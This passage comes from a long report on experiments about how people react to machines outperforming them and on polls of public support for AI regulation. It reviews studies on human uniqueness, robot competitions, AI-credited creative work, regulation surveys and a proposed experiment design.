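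Its members have careers and status to protect, and some of their complaints are about that. But whether a few companies hold too much power, and whether anyone can hold them to account, doesn't depend on those interests. The advisory group's experience is some evidence that requests alone don't bind the companies. However, the group had asked for a rule about good research practice, and a company might take a request about public safety more seriously.

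## Experiments on losing to machines and on what makes people human

Mathematicians who thought about leaving their subject in 2026 had several reasons at once, and a survey can't separate those reasons. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as how fast a robot works or who gets the credit for a slogan, and randomly assign people to each version. If the groups then behave differently, and are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the change probably caused the difference.

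### Which traits people call essential

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, got their idea from hearing people talk about AlphaGo. Santoro recalled that people "often seemed defensive" and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

Their 2023 paper, *The AI Effect*, reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could already do to some extent: doing computations, using language, following rules, forecasting, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans: having culture, beliefs, humour, morals, spirituality, desires, happiness, love, a personality and relationships. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and they rated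 humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

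Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to test other explanations. Thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms might have the same effect, or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The last study used no article, and the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

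He and Santoro also predicted that people who read about AI would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential, but this didn't happen. Participants gave more weight to love and humour, but no less to logic. This "AI effect" therefore differs from the older one of the same name, in which people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it.

This may be because they didn't yet feel beaten at logic. The 200 raters thought people were still better than AI even at computation and memory, so the experiments tested how people react to machines becoming more like them rather than outperforming them. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such programs routinely still feel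 threatened.

It is also unclear whether threat explains the result. People who felt that human distinctiveness was threatened would give these ratings, but so would people who felt no threat and took "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart". If machines can use logic, it no longer sets humans apart, so it would be sensible to rate other traits as more essential.

Some evidence suggests that people also change how they present themselves. In research by the psychologist Adam Waytz, described in Esade's *The invisible shift*, graduating science and engineering students who read about AI taking human jobs became more likely to stress creative abilities, such as imagination, on their résumés. Professional graphic designers reacted similarly. This could be a sensible way to look for work, but machines may come to match human creativity too, and *Mathematical methods and human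 thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns against defending human worth with an ever-shrinking list of things AI can't do.

Belief in human uniqueness seems to be only weakly linked to disliking AI at work. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, surveyed 296 Polish students. Those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less positive about AI as a colleague, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the belief accounted for about 5% of the variation in attitudes. Anxiety about interacting with AI was much more strongly correlated with those attitudes (−0.56, or about 32% of the variation).

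Even the weak correlation is hard to interpret, because one of the four statements that measured students' attitudes was that using AI at work raised no moral objection. A student who objected to how companies had collected training data would score as more negative about AI, whatever she thought about human uniqueness.

### Humanlike machines and superhuman ones

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) investigated whether machines change how people see and treat one another. Their theory starts from earlier research on two dimensions by which people judge minds. Agency is the ability to plan, remember and act on intentions. Experience is the ability to feel pain, pleasure and emotion, and people treat it as more basic to being human. People therefore attribute a humanlike mind to a machine that seems to understand and express emotion, though a lesser one than a person's.

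How people then judge humans and machines depends on whether they see the machine as roughly their own kind. If they do, their opinion of the machine rises and their opinion of people falls, so the two seem more alike. Psychologists call this assimilation. If the machine is too extreme to belong with humans, people use it as a standard of comparison and see humans as less like it, which is a contrast effect. Kim and McGill cite an earlier experiment in which people thought themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the former racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

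Kim and McGill ran five main studies. In the first, participants who saw more emotional and social ability in AI-powered robots attributed more mind to them, and were also more willing to support inconsiderate treatment of employees. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes the second, which used a dancing robot. When the robot's other abilities were comparable to a human's, seeing it dance led participants to rate people as more mechanical or animal-like. When the researchers said that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, seeing it dance instead led participants to rate people as more human. In the third study, participants attributed less mind to an AI that seemed clever but not emotional, and it harmed their view of humans less.

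The theory therefore predicts that a sympathetic customer-service chatbot will make callers think a little less of the employee who takes over. A machine with abilities obviously unlike a human's should make them think more of the employee, and a chess engine, which shows no feelings, should make little difference.

The theory's prediction is less clear for machines that outperform people. X-ray vision is not a human skill, so a robot that has it is not beating people at something they do. Kim and McGill did not test a machine like AlphaGo, which was superhuman at something people do and take pride in. Current chatbots can comfort a user and prove a theorem in the same conversation, so people might see them as humanlike or as alien.

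These results are compatible with Santoro and Monin's. A person can decide that feelings matter more to being human and still notice fewer of them in the woman behind the counter. Kim and McGill cite Santoro and Monin, along with a 2020 study by Cha and others, as evidence that people now place more weight on emotion and similar traits. If so, a machine that seems emotional would be especially likely to make people see less difference between humans and machines.

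### Competing with a robot for money

*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which 60 people from a student pool each competed against a robot arm for ten two-minute rounds. Sitting opposite each other, the person and the robot counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin marked with the right number. The robot's speed and the prize, which ranged from 10 cents to $3.80, varied at random between rounds.

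A lottery decided each prize. The person's percentage chance of winning was 50, plus their own score, minus the robot's. Someone who scored 20 had a 60% chance against a robot that scored 10 and a 30% chance against one that scored 40. Each correct answer added one percentage point however fast the robot was, so a person who cared only about money and effort had no reason to slow down when the robot sped up.

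The researchers expected people to slow down anyway, because losses hurt more than equal gains please. A person with a good chance of winning has come to expect the prize and works to avoid disappointment, while a person with a poor chance has less to be disappointed about. In their model, one more percentage point is worth

*v* × [1 + (λ − 1)(2*p* − 1)] / 100,

where *v* is the prize, *p* is the chance of winning and λ is how many times more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. If λ is 2 and the prize is $2, another correct answer is worth 2.4 cents to someone with a 60% chance but only 1.2 cents to someone with a 30% chance.

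People did slow down slightly. They averaged about 20 correct answers, and they gave 1.7 fewer (8.4%) when the robot scored 45 than when it scored 5. One participant skipped rounds that were "too low in payout or too high in difficulty", but the researchers couldn't detect any overall effect of the size of the prize. This is a problem for a theory based on people wanting to win the prize. The researchers suggest that a robotic voice, which announced the odds every five seconds, may have distracted people from the money.

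Participants also rated a faster robot as more competent but less likeable, and felt less confident of their own ability, though that ability hadn't changed. The drop in confidence remained after the researchers controlled for participants' lower scores.

The researchers reanalysed an earlier contest between two humans and found almost the same average effect as with a machine opponent, though with less certainty. A strong opponent may therefore be discouraging whether or not it is a machine.

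A second experiment suggests that people were discouraged more by a lower chance of winning money than by being outperformed. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people the same task but changed the prize formula so that the robot's score raised their chance of winning. A faster robot no longer discouraged them, and may have encouraged them slightly. They also liked a faster robot more, whereas the first group had liked it less. Their confidence in their own ability still fell as the robot got faster, but by less than a third as much as in the first experiment.

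In the second experiment, people lost nothing when the robot outperformed them, and most of the bad feeling disappeared. The remaining loss of confidence seems to reflect a symbolic threat more than a realistic one. It was small, but counting letters is not a skill central to anyone's life. Tesser's work on social comparison would predict a much larger effect on someone who had studied Go since childhood.

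A machine can also weaken motivation because it isn't a person. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019) had people complete a task in sequence with either humans or robots, on the same financial terms. Those who worked with robots performed worse. The researchers connect this to social incentives. People may work harder when they care about a colleague or feel watched by one, and they are unlikely to feel that way about a robot.

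### Help from AI and work credited to it

AI more often offers to help people with their work than competes with them for a prize. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Help came from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the worker either had or hadn't asked for it. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

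When the worker had asked for help, ChatGPT was more threatening than Taylor, by about half a standard deviation. Unrequested help was more threatening from either source, and Taylor's was just as threatening as ChatGPT's. In a second experiment with 571 workers, it made no significant difference whether an AI waited for permission to help or drafted the slides without asking. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. Participants were only imagining the situation, though, and some people who say they would refuse help may accept it close to a deadline.

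Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, gave 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands a short but real task: rating three slogans for a public campaign to get people to drink more water. Participants came from panels designed to represent each country's population. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them, and half read that AI-powered marketing software had. Before and after the task, participants rated how meaningful it was on a seven-point scale. At the end, they could suggest their own slogan.

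Crediting the slogans to AI lowered the task's meaning rating by less than a tenth of a point. The effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two countries, and even then it was only just significant in one of their two analyses. Doing the task lowered the rating more than crediting AI did. Among Dutch participants who thought a professional had written the slogans, the rating fell by nearly half a point between the first question and the second.

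The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants suggested a slogan, and crediting the work to AI lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have contributed. Most of the drop came from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the countries could also be due to chance, so the study is poor evidence that Dutch people mind AI more than Americans do.

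Being outperformed can't easily explain the drop, because participants rated the slogans lower when they thought AI had written them. One might expect people who think the machine did badly to offer something better. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought human ideas were no longer needed, or felt that AI was intruding on creative work. Some may also have been reluctant to give a free idea to a campaign that, as far as they knew, hadn't paid a writer.

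Abel and Johnson, whose readers wouldn't pay more for a human ending to a story, found the opposite result for effort. People who thought ChatGPT had written the story typed about 19% more words in a transcription task. Nikolova and colleagues point out that only people who had chosen to continue did that task, and that copying text is different from inventing a slogan. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that AI reduces or increases people's effort.

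### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market to test two common reasons for thinking people will keep a role in creative work. One is that humans have better taste, so they will direct the machines even if machines do the routine labour. The other is that customers want a human involved. Across three studies with 1,025 Americans, they found no evidence for either reason.

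In a July 2026 experiment, 296 people each designed three simple computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and told an AI coding agent how to improve it. They could send three messages and play the game between messages. The agent wrote all the code, so people contributed ideas and judgment.

For the rival games, a language model received a general instruction to make the same starting game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one short paragraph, which went to the same coding agent. The model couldn't play the result or ask for changes, which gave the people an advantage.

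Each buyer then tried a redesigned game and named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the original. A spinner chose a random price, and if it was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid that price and got the game. Buyers gain nothing by understating their maximum, because it affects only whether they buy, not the price they pay. The game's designer received a bonus equal to the buyer's maximum.

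Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The researchers then recruited 180 people with creative jobs, of whom 51 worked in video games, 70 were graphic designers and 59 made online content. A separate group of 549 buyers judged their games. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs', but buyers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The best human games did not beat the best AI games either, although the human games came from hundreds of different designers and the AI's came from one model with one instruction.

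The AI may have won because it had more ideas. Amateurs wrote about 60 words per game and professionals 89, while the AI's single message averaged 235. Professional game designers normally spend months on a game rather than three messages, so more time might have helped the humans.

Before they saw what the AI could do, the designers expected to win. Amateurs predicted that the AI's game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. They had been overconfident but not in denial, since they accepted the evidence when they saw it. Having a cash reward for accurate predictions and no reputation to protect probably helped.

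The designers also enjoyed the work. Over 80% were at least moderately proud of their games, and most would have paid to make one rather than skip the task. After watching the AI, they made games that buyers rated as more creative and polished, but their pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and their enjoyment didn't change significantly. The fall in pride is only just statistically significant and is one of several outcomes the researchers tested, so the result needs to be replicated.

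To find out whether buyers cared about human involvement, the researchers told some of them who had designed each game. These buyers offered 6.0 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, practically the same as the 6.8 cents more offered by buyers who weren't told. Buyers who weren't told hadn't guessed, since they thought the AI's games and the human ones were about equally likely to be human-made. Those who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games, so they hadn't ignored the information. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

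Despite this result, sellers might be able to charge more for a game if they could truthfully say it involved no AI. The experiment didn't test this, because every game was made with AI and the labels compared a person who had worked with AI with an AI on its own. Raj and colleagues' readers marked stories down equally in both cases. If buyers of games do the same, both labels would reduce a game's appeal equally, and the experiment couldn't detect the reduction.

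The kind of product probably matters too. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred human work most strongly for products that express something about their owner, which a minute with a falling-blocks game hardly does. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many ordinary jobs, but are less sure about music and books, where buyers often follow a particular artist.

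### From one session to many years

The robot contest took about 45 minutes and the main game study about an hour, but a reaction can wear off or build up over months or years. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment in which access to ChatGPT made professionals more satisfied with their jobs, but the improvement was gone two weeks later. The penalty that Raj and colleagues found for AI-written stories was still there after fifteen months. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a Finnish study that found no relationship between how much workers used AI and their job satisfaction. Small losses of meaning in an experiment therefore don't necessarily become large ones at work.

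The participants also had little to lose. Few people who rate a slogan about drinking water have made a career of writing slogans, and even the professionals in the game market had not staked their reputations on a game that took minutes to design. Nothing in these experiments compares to Lee Sedol's description of his world collapsing, and researchers could hardly justify causing that kind of distress.

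A community may also become more comfortable with machines without anyone changing their mind, because people who hate working with a machine may leave and people who have never known the work without it may join. An experiment that questions one set of people for an hour can't detect this change.

Unlike communities, participants in an experiment also can't change the rules. Chess organisers banned phones, and Hollywood's screenwriters negotiated over who would be paid for a rewrite. In the robot experiments, changing the pay formula was enough to remove the discouragement. A union can't compare two contracts under identical conditions, but it can learn from such an experiment that it matters whether a machine's success raises or lowers its members' pay.

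Researchers would have to question the same people for years to learn how a profession's values change. They could ask young mathematicians every year what they value in a proof and whether they intend to stay in the field, and keep asking those who leave. They would also need to start before the next major result, so that nobody could revise their earlier answers to fit it.

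## Whether being outperformed changes public support for AI oversight

Santoro and Monin studied how news about AI changes people's idea of what makes them human. Few researchers have asked whether such news also changes what people want governments to do about AI. Outperformance can raise support for AI oversight through threat only if people hear that a machine did better than skilled humans, feel threatened by the news, and want stricter rules because of the threat. Someone who hears that AI has proved a famous theorem may not care, or may feel uneasy and still see no need for new laws.

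If the news has little effect on how threatened people feel, or if feeling threatened has little effect on support for rules, the news will barely change support through this route. Suppose the news raises feelings of threat by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of threat raises support for rules by 0.5 standard deviations. The news then raises support by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations, which a small experiment could easily miss. People may also want rules without feeling threatened, because a more capable machine could do more damage.

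### Polls on AI regulation

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,980 Americans from October, in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day.

Measured support for AI regulation depends on what a poll asks. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but a voter could favour such an agency without wanting more rules.

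Polls about the pace of AI vary even more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults interviewed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly. In the same month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of voters in which half thought so. Two polls a few weeks apart can therefore differ by 14 percentage points without any change in public opinion.

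Navigator Research also asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. Only 21% chose AI companies. Many people seem to want regulation that includes something close to outside testing.

Support is high in other countries too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average was well above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

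People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could tell how much each one affected people's choices. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as either the preference for governments over companies or the preference for international over national rules. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

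### Opinion before and after AI's successes

Support for managing AI was high before chatbots could write well. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 82% agreed that robots and AI should be carefully managed. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol by then, but few Americans had used a machine that did anything they took pride in.

ChatGPT gave millions of people the experience of being outperformed by a machine, and worry about AI rose after its release. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, two weeks after the release, and 52% were in August 2023. Politicians may have moved in the same direction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials shifted towards majority support for regulation between surveys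 in 2022 and 2023.

But there was other news about AI in those months. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Hollywood's writers went on strike. These polls can't show whether people were reacting to the chatbot's skill, the experts' warnings or the threat to jobs.

Polls from 2023 and 2026 are also hard to compare. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in 2023, and Labow reports 64% in 2026. However, 19% of people in the 2023 survey were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll chose an answer. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share rose from about 60% to 66%, and even this rise may come from other differences between the surveys.

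The best trend data for 2026 come from Navigator Research, which repeated its questions. Support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation was still far ahead, at 61%.

The increase since August coincided with the Navier–Stokes announcement and the Fields medallists' protest, but also with the campaign for the November elections, when many voters were unhappy about data centres. In the survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report, 78% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres. None of the published results shows whether respondents had heard of the new proofs. All of these polls also finished before the Riemann proof was announced on 20 November, so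 they don't measure the public's reaction to it.

### Does a better machine feel threatening?

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke found that people felt their status was threatened when they worked with a machine that did job-relevant tasks better than humans. This happened both in a laboratory experiment where 104 people met a robot and in an online version where 589 people dealt with a simulated AI. Contrary to Grundke's expectation, people who felt more threatened were also more willing to interact with the machine, so threat may sometimes encourage adoption instead of resistance.

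Using AI may make people less willing to restrict it. In an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who received help from generative AI saw it as more beneficial and were less supportive of limiting its use than people who received no help. They did not feel more at risk. People who get good help from AI see what it can do, but they would also lose that help if the government banned it.

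People may care more about how much power a machine has than about how skilled it is. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) asked 891 people in Germany about AI that recognises patterns, makes predictions, gives recommendations or takes decisions alone. Respondents did not find AI very threatening when it diagnosed an illness or recommended a treatment, but they did when it decided the treatment by itself. A patient can welcome a machine that diagnoses better than her doctor and still want a doctor to decide on the treatment.

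### Does threat change what people want?

Baobao Zhang, the political scientist who ran the 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, also tested whether warnings about automation change people's politics. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), the warnings didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for automation in any of her three experiments. They didn't reduce opposition to globalisation either. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs.

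Zhang and Anil Menon later tested more alarming forecasts, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment, but an earlier date didn't generally worry them more. The forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. This result bears more directly on AI oversight than Zhang's earlier ones, because limits on automation would restrict how companies use the technology.

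Other researchers have found that worry affects policy preferences, though they disagree about which ones. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people worried about technology at work were more likely to support slowing it down, but hardly more likely to want compensation for the workers affected. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. These workers also planned to join a union rather than retrain.

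Some experiments may find no average effect because people's opposite reactions cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effect on jobs. The information reduced their worries, but it moved their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. Heinrich and Witko found that information about AI replacing jobs raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, cite this experiment as one of the few studies of why citizens support such rules.

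Researchers have also tested threats other than job loss. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or described benefits. Warnings of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The warnings did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely.

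This matters to the debate over AI rules because some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes. But it doesn't show that warnings increase support for oversight. Although Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance in one of the three experiments, the main article doesn't report the results for that question.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about a fictional AI office assistant called Corion. Some versions said Corion could set its own goals and turn itself on, while others said it had moods and could feel pleasure at a cool breeze. Each participant then both rated how harmful AI in general might be and said whether they supported bans on some advanced kinds of AI.

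Participants who read that Corion was autonomous thought AI was more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, but were no more likely to support bans. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last and largest. Yet people who thought AI was more harmful were much more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58).

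Fear of AI and support for bans go together, but the experiments were too small to rule out that one causes the other. In the largest, with 1,451 people, describing an imaginary assistant called Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.58 between perceived harm and support for bans were causal, support would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. A few sentences about an imaginary assistant may not frighten people enough to test whether fear changes their support for bans.

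### Robots that beat people

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing whether news that machines outperform people makes people feel threatened, and whether that threat then affects their views on policy. The researchers showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Half of the participants saw an android with skin, hair and clothes, built to look like its engineer. The others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine.

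The researchers also varied what the video said about the robots' abilities. Some participants heard that a new generation of robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated how much robots threatened jobs, resources and safety (a realistic threat) and human uniqueness and identity (a distinctiveness threat). Finally, they said how much they supported an American government robotics programme and spending taxpayers' money on such research.

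Hearing that robots outperform people had no overall effect on how threatened participants felt or how much they supported research. It changed their average ratings only when the robot looked human.

| Rating | Android, no comparison | Android that beats humans | NAO, no comparison | NAO that beats humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.56 | 3.74 | 3.65 |
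| Support for research (1–10) | 5.94 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.85 |

The three changes for the android are statistically significant, though the change in support for research is only barely so. None of the changes for NAO are significant. These results are hard to apply to today's AI, which usually has no body but can write much like a person. People might react to it as they would to the android, or they might feel no more threatened than those who watched NAO.

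The experiment also doesn't measure support for AI oversight. People may oppose public spending on robots without wanting to regulate the companies that make them, or support the research and still want strict rules. Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and Pauketat and colleagues asked about AI more directly, but none compared how people respond to news that machines beat humans with how they respond to news that machines don't. So there is still no good test of whether being outperformed makes people feel threatened and therefore want more AI oversight.

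In the robot experiment, support for research was lower among people who felt a realistic threat (a correlation of −0.45) and among those who felt that human identity was threatened (−0.30). People who felt one threat more strongly also tended to feel the other more strongly (0.65). These three correlations can be used to estimate how each threat relates to support among people who feel the other equally strongly. The correlation for identity threat almost disappears (about −0.01), while the one for realistic threat weakens only to −0.35.

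In this sample, people who worried about human uniqueness opposed robotics research mainly because, or at least only when, they also worried about jobs and safety. This is evidence against the idea that opposition to AI is mostly wounded pride. But it is only one study, and people whose sense of uniqueness is shaken might become more worried about safety as a result. Identity threat would then still matter, but it would act by increasing realistic threat.

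### Distrust, jobs and safety

Other concerns could explain the high support for AI oversight, even if nobody feels outperformed. People may distrust AI companies, fear for jobs, think the technology is dangerous, or all three.

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 71% of Americans have no trust at all in big technology companies to act in society's interest over data centres, and call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. Bullock and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and likewise found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, however, trust in technology firms made no significant difference to whether people thought AI requires regulation.

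The findings may conflict because the questions differed. A person who trusts the companies may still agree that AI needs some rules, as cars and medicines do, but oppose a ban. Distrust of the companies may therefore affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any. It also doesn't explain why people turn to the government, since 59% of those in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey didn't trust the national government on data centres either.

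Concern for workers is just as common. Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans think protecting workers should be a high priority in AI policy. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant differences in support for regulation between occupations, which suggests that people don't support it to save their own jobs. They may be thinking of other workers. Arntz and colleagues found that most people saw automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

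Safety is the most common concern about AI in the polls. When Navigator Research asked Americans for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams, weapons and threats to humanity. Another 35% chose economic harm, and 35% chose social harm, such as fake content and students failing to develop skills. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support regulating it, as did Bullock and colleagues.

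That last finding doesn't show that symbolic threat is unimportant, because polls designed like this can't measure it separately. "Risk" can mean an accident, a lost job or a world in which human talent counts for little, so people with any of these worries could call AI risky. Navigator's list also has no option for someone who simply finds it humbling that a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis.

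A German telephone survey came closer to asking about outperformance, though it asked about AI matching human work rather than surpassing it. In June 2023, interviewers asked 1,506 people whether AI would produce work indistinguishable from that of humans, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used the answers to model which opinions depend on which others. The strong influences they identify are people's political views and whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The belief that AI will match human work is not on their list.

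Survey results give another reason to doubt that wounded pride explains much of the demand for strict rules. Turing expected people who make their living with their intellect to be the most defensive about thinking machines. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with more education were indeed more likely to say that AI requires regulation. But people who combined high education and income with managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. They may have had more status to lose, but they probably also expected to gain more from AI.

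### A study that could separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying each of them independently. Researchers would first ask a national sample which skills they take pride in, what work they do, how far they trust AI companies and what rules they want. A few weeks later, the same people would read about an AI system for translation, say. The researchers would randomly vary four facts about it:

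- whether it does better or worse than skilled translators in a blind comparison
- whether translators keep their jobs and pay
- whether the company lets outside experts test it
- whether it only drafts text or can also send messages and act on its own.

Participants would then rate realistic and symbolic threat separately and say whether they support policies such as outside testing, limits on automation, help for workers and jobs reserved for people. If wounded pride matters, news that the machine is better should raise support for rules even when nobody loses work, the company behaves well and the system can't act alone. The effect should be largest among people who take pride in their command of languages. If distrust matters more, the company's refusal to allow testing should raise support more than the news does.

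The researchers should ask half of the participants about policy before asking them about threat, because a page of questions about threats to humanity could itself make people want rules. They would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, as small as the one Pauketat and colleagues could have missed. That sample would be enough for all four comparisons, because each person would count towards every one.

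A cheaper method would be to use a daily poll of a few hundred randomly chosen people and compare those interviewed just before a major AI result with those interviewed just after. The two groups should otherwise be alike, unless other big news broke on the same day. The pollsters would also have to ask whether people had heard about the result.

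## How these reactions enter the argument over AI policy

Officials can't act on an illustrator's complaint that an AI company copied her portfolio until someone turns it into a specific request. A union or campaign usually does this by deciding what remedy to seek and who has the power to grant it. For example, the Hollywood screenwriters' guild bargained with the studios to protect its members' fees. Visual artists who wanted consent and payment sued the AI companies and lobbied Congress.

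Demands for consent, pay, labels and credit for authorship mainly concern a group's own trade, whereas demands for outside testing and limits on the most powerful systems concern everyone. One way to tell them apart is to ask who would gain. If outside testers find that a chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas, and the company fixes it, the public is safer, but illustrators don't regain lost commissions.

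Some demands for human oversight can protect both the public and the incomes of the people making them. A rule that only a qualified translator may approve a medicine leaflet protects patients if machines still make dangerous errors, and it protects translators' fees either way. A health ministry needs to judge the rule by how often machines get a dosage wrong, rather than by the translators' motives.

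Groups also have a practical reason to take up the wider demands, because few voters are actors or illustrators. In March 2026 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside Christian organisations and campaigns such as Pause AI. Its organisers say it is "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". The actors' union also bargains with studios over digital copies of its members, so it is pursuing both kinds of demand.

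### The Royal Society letter

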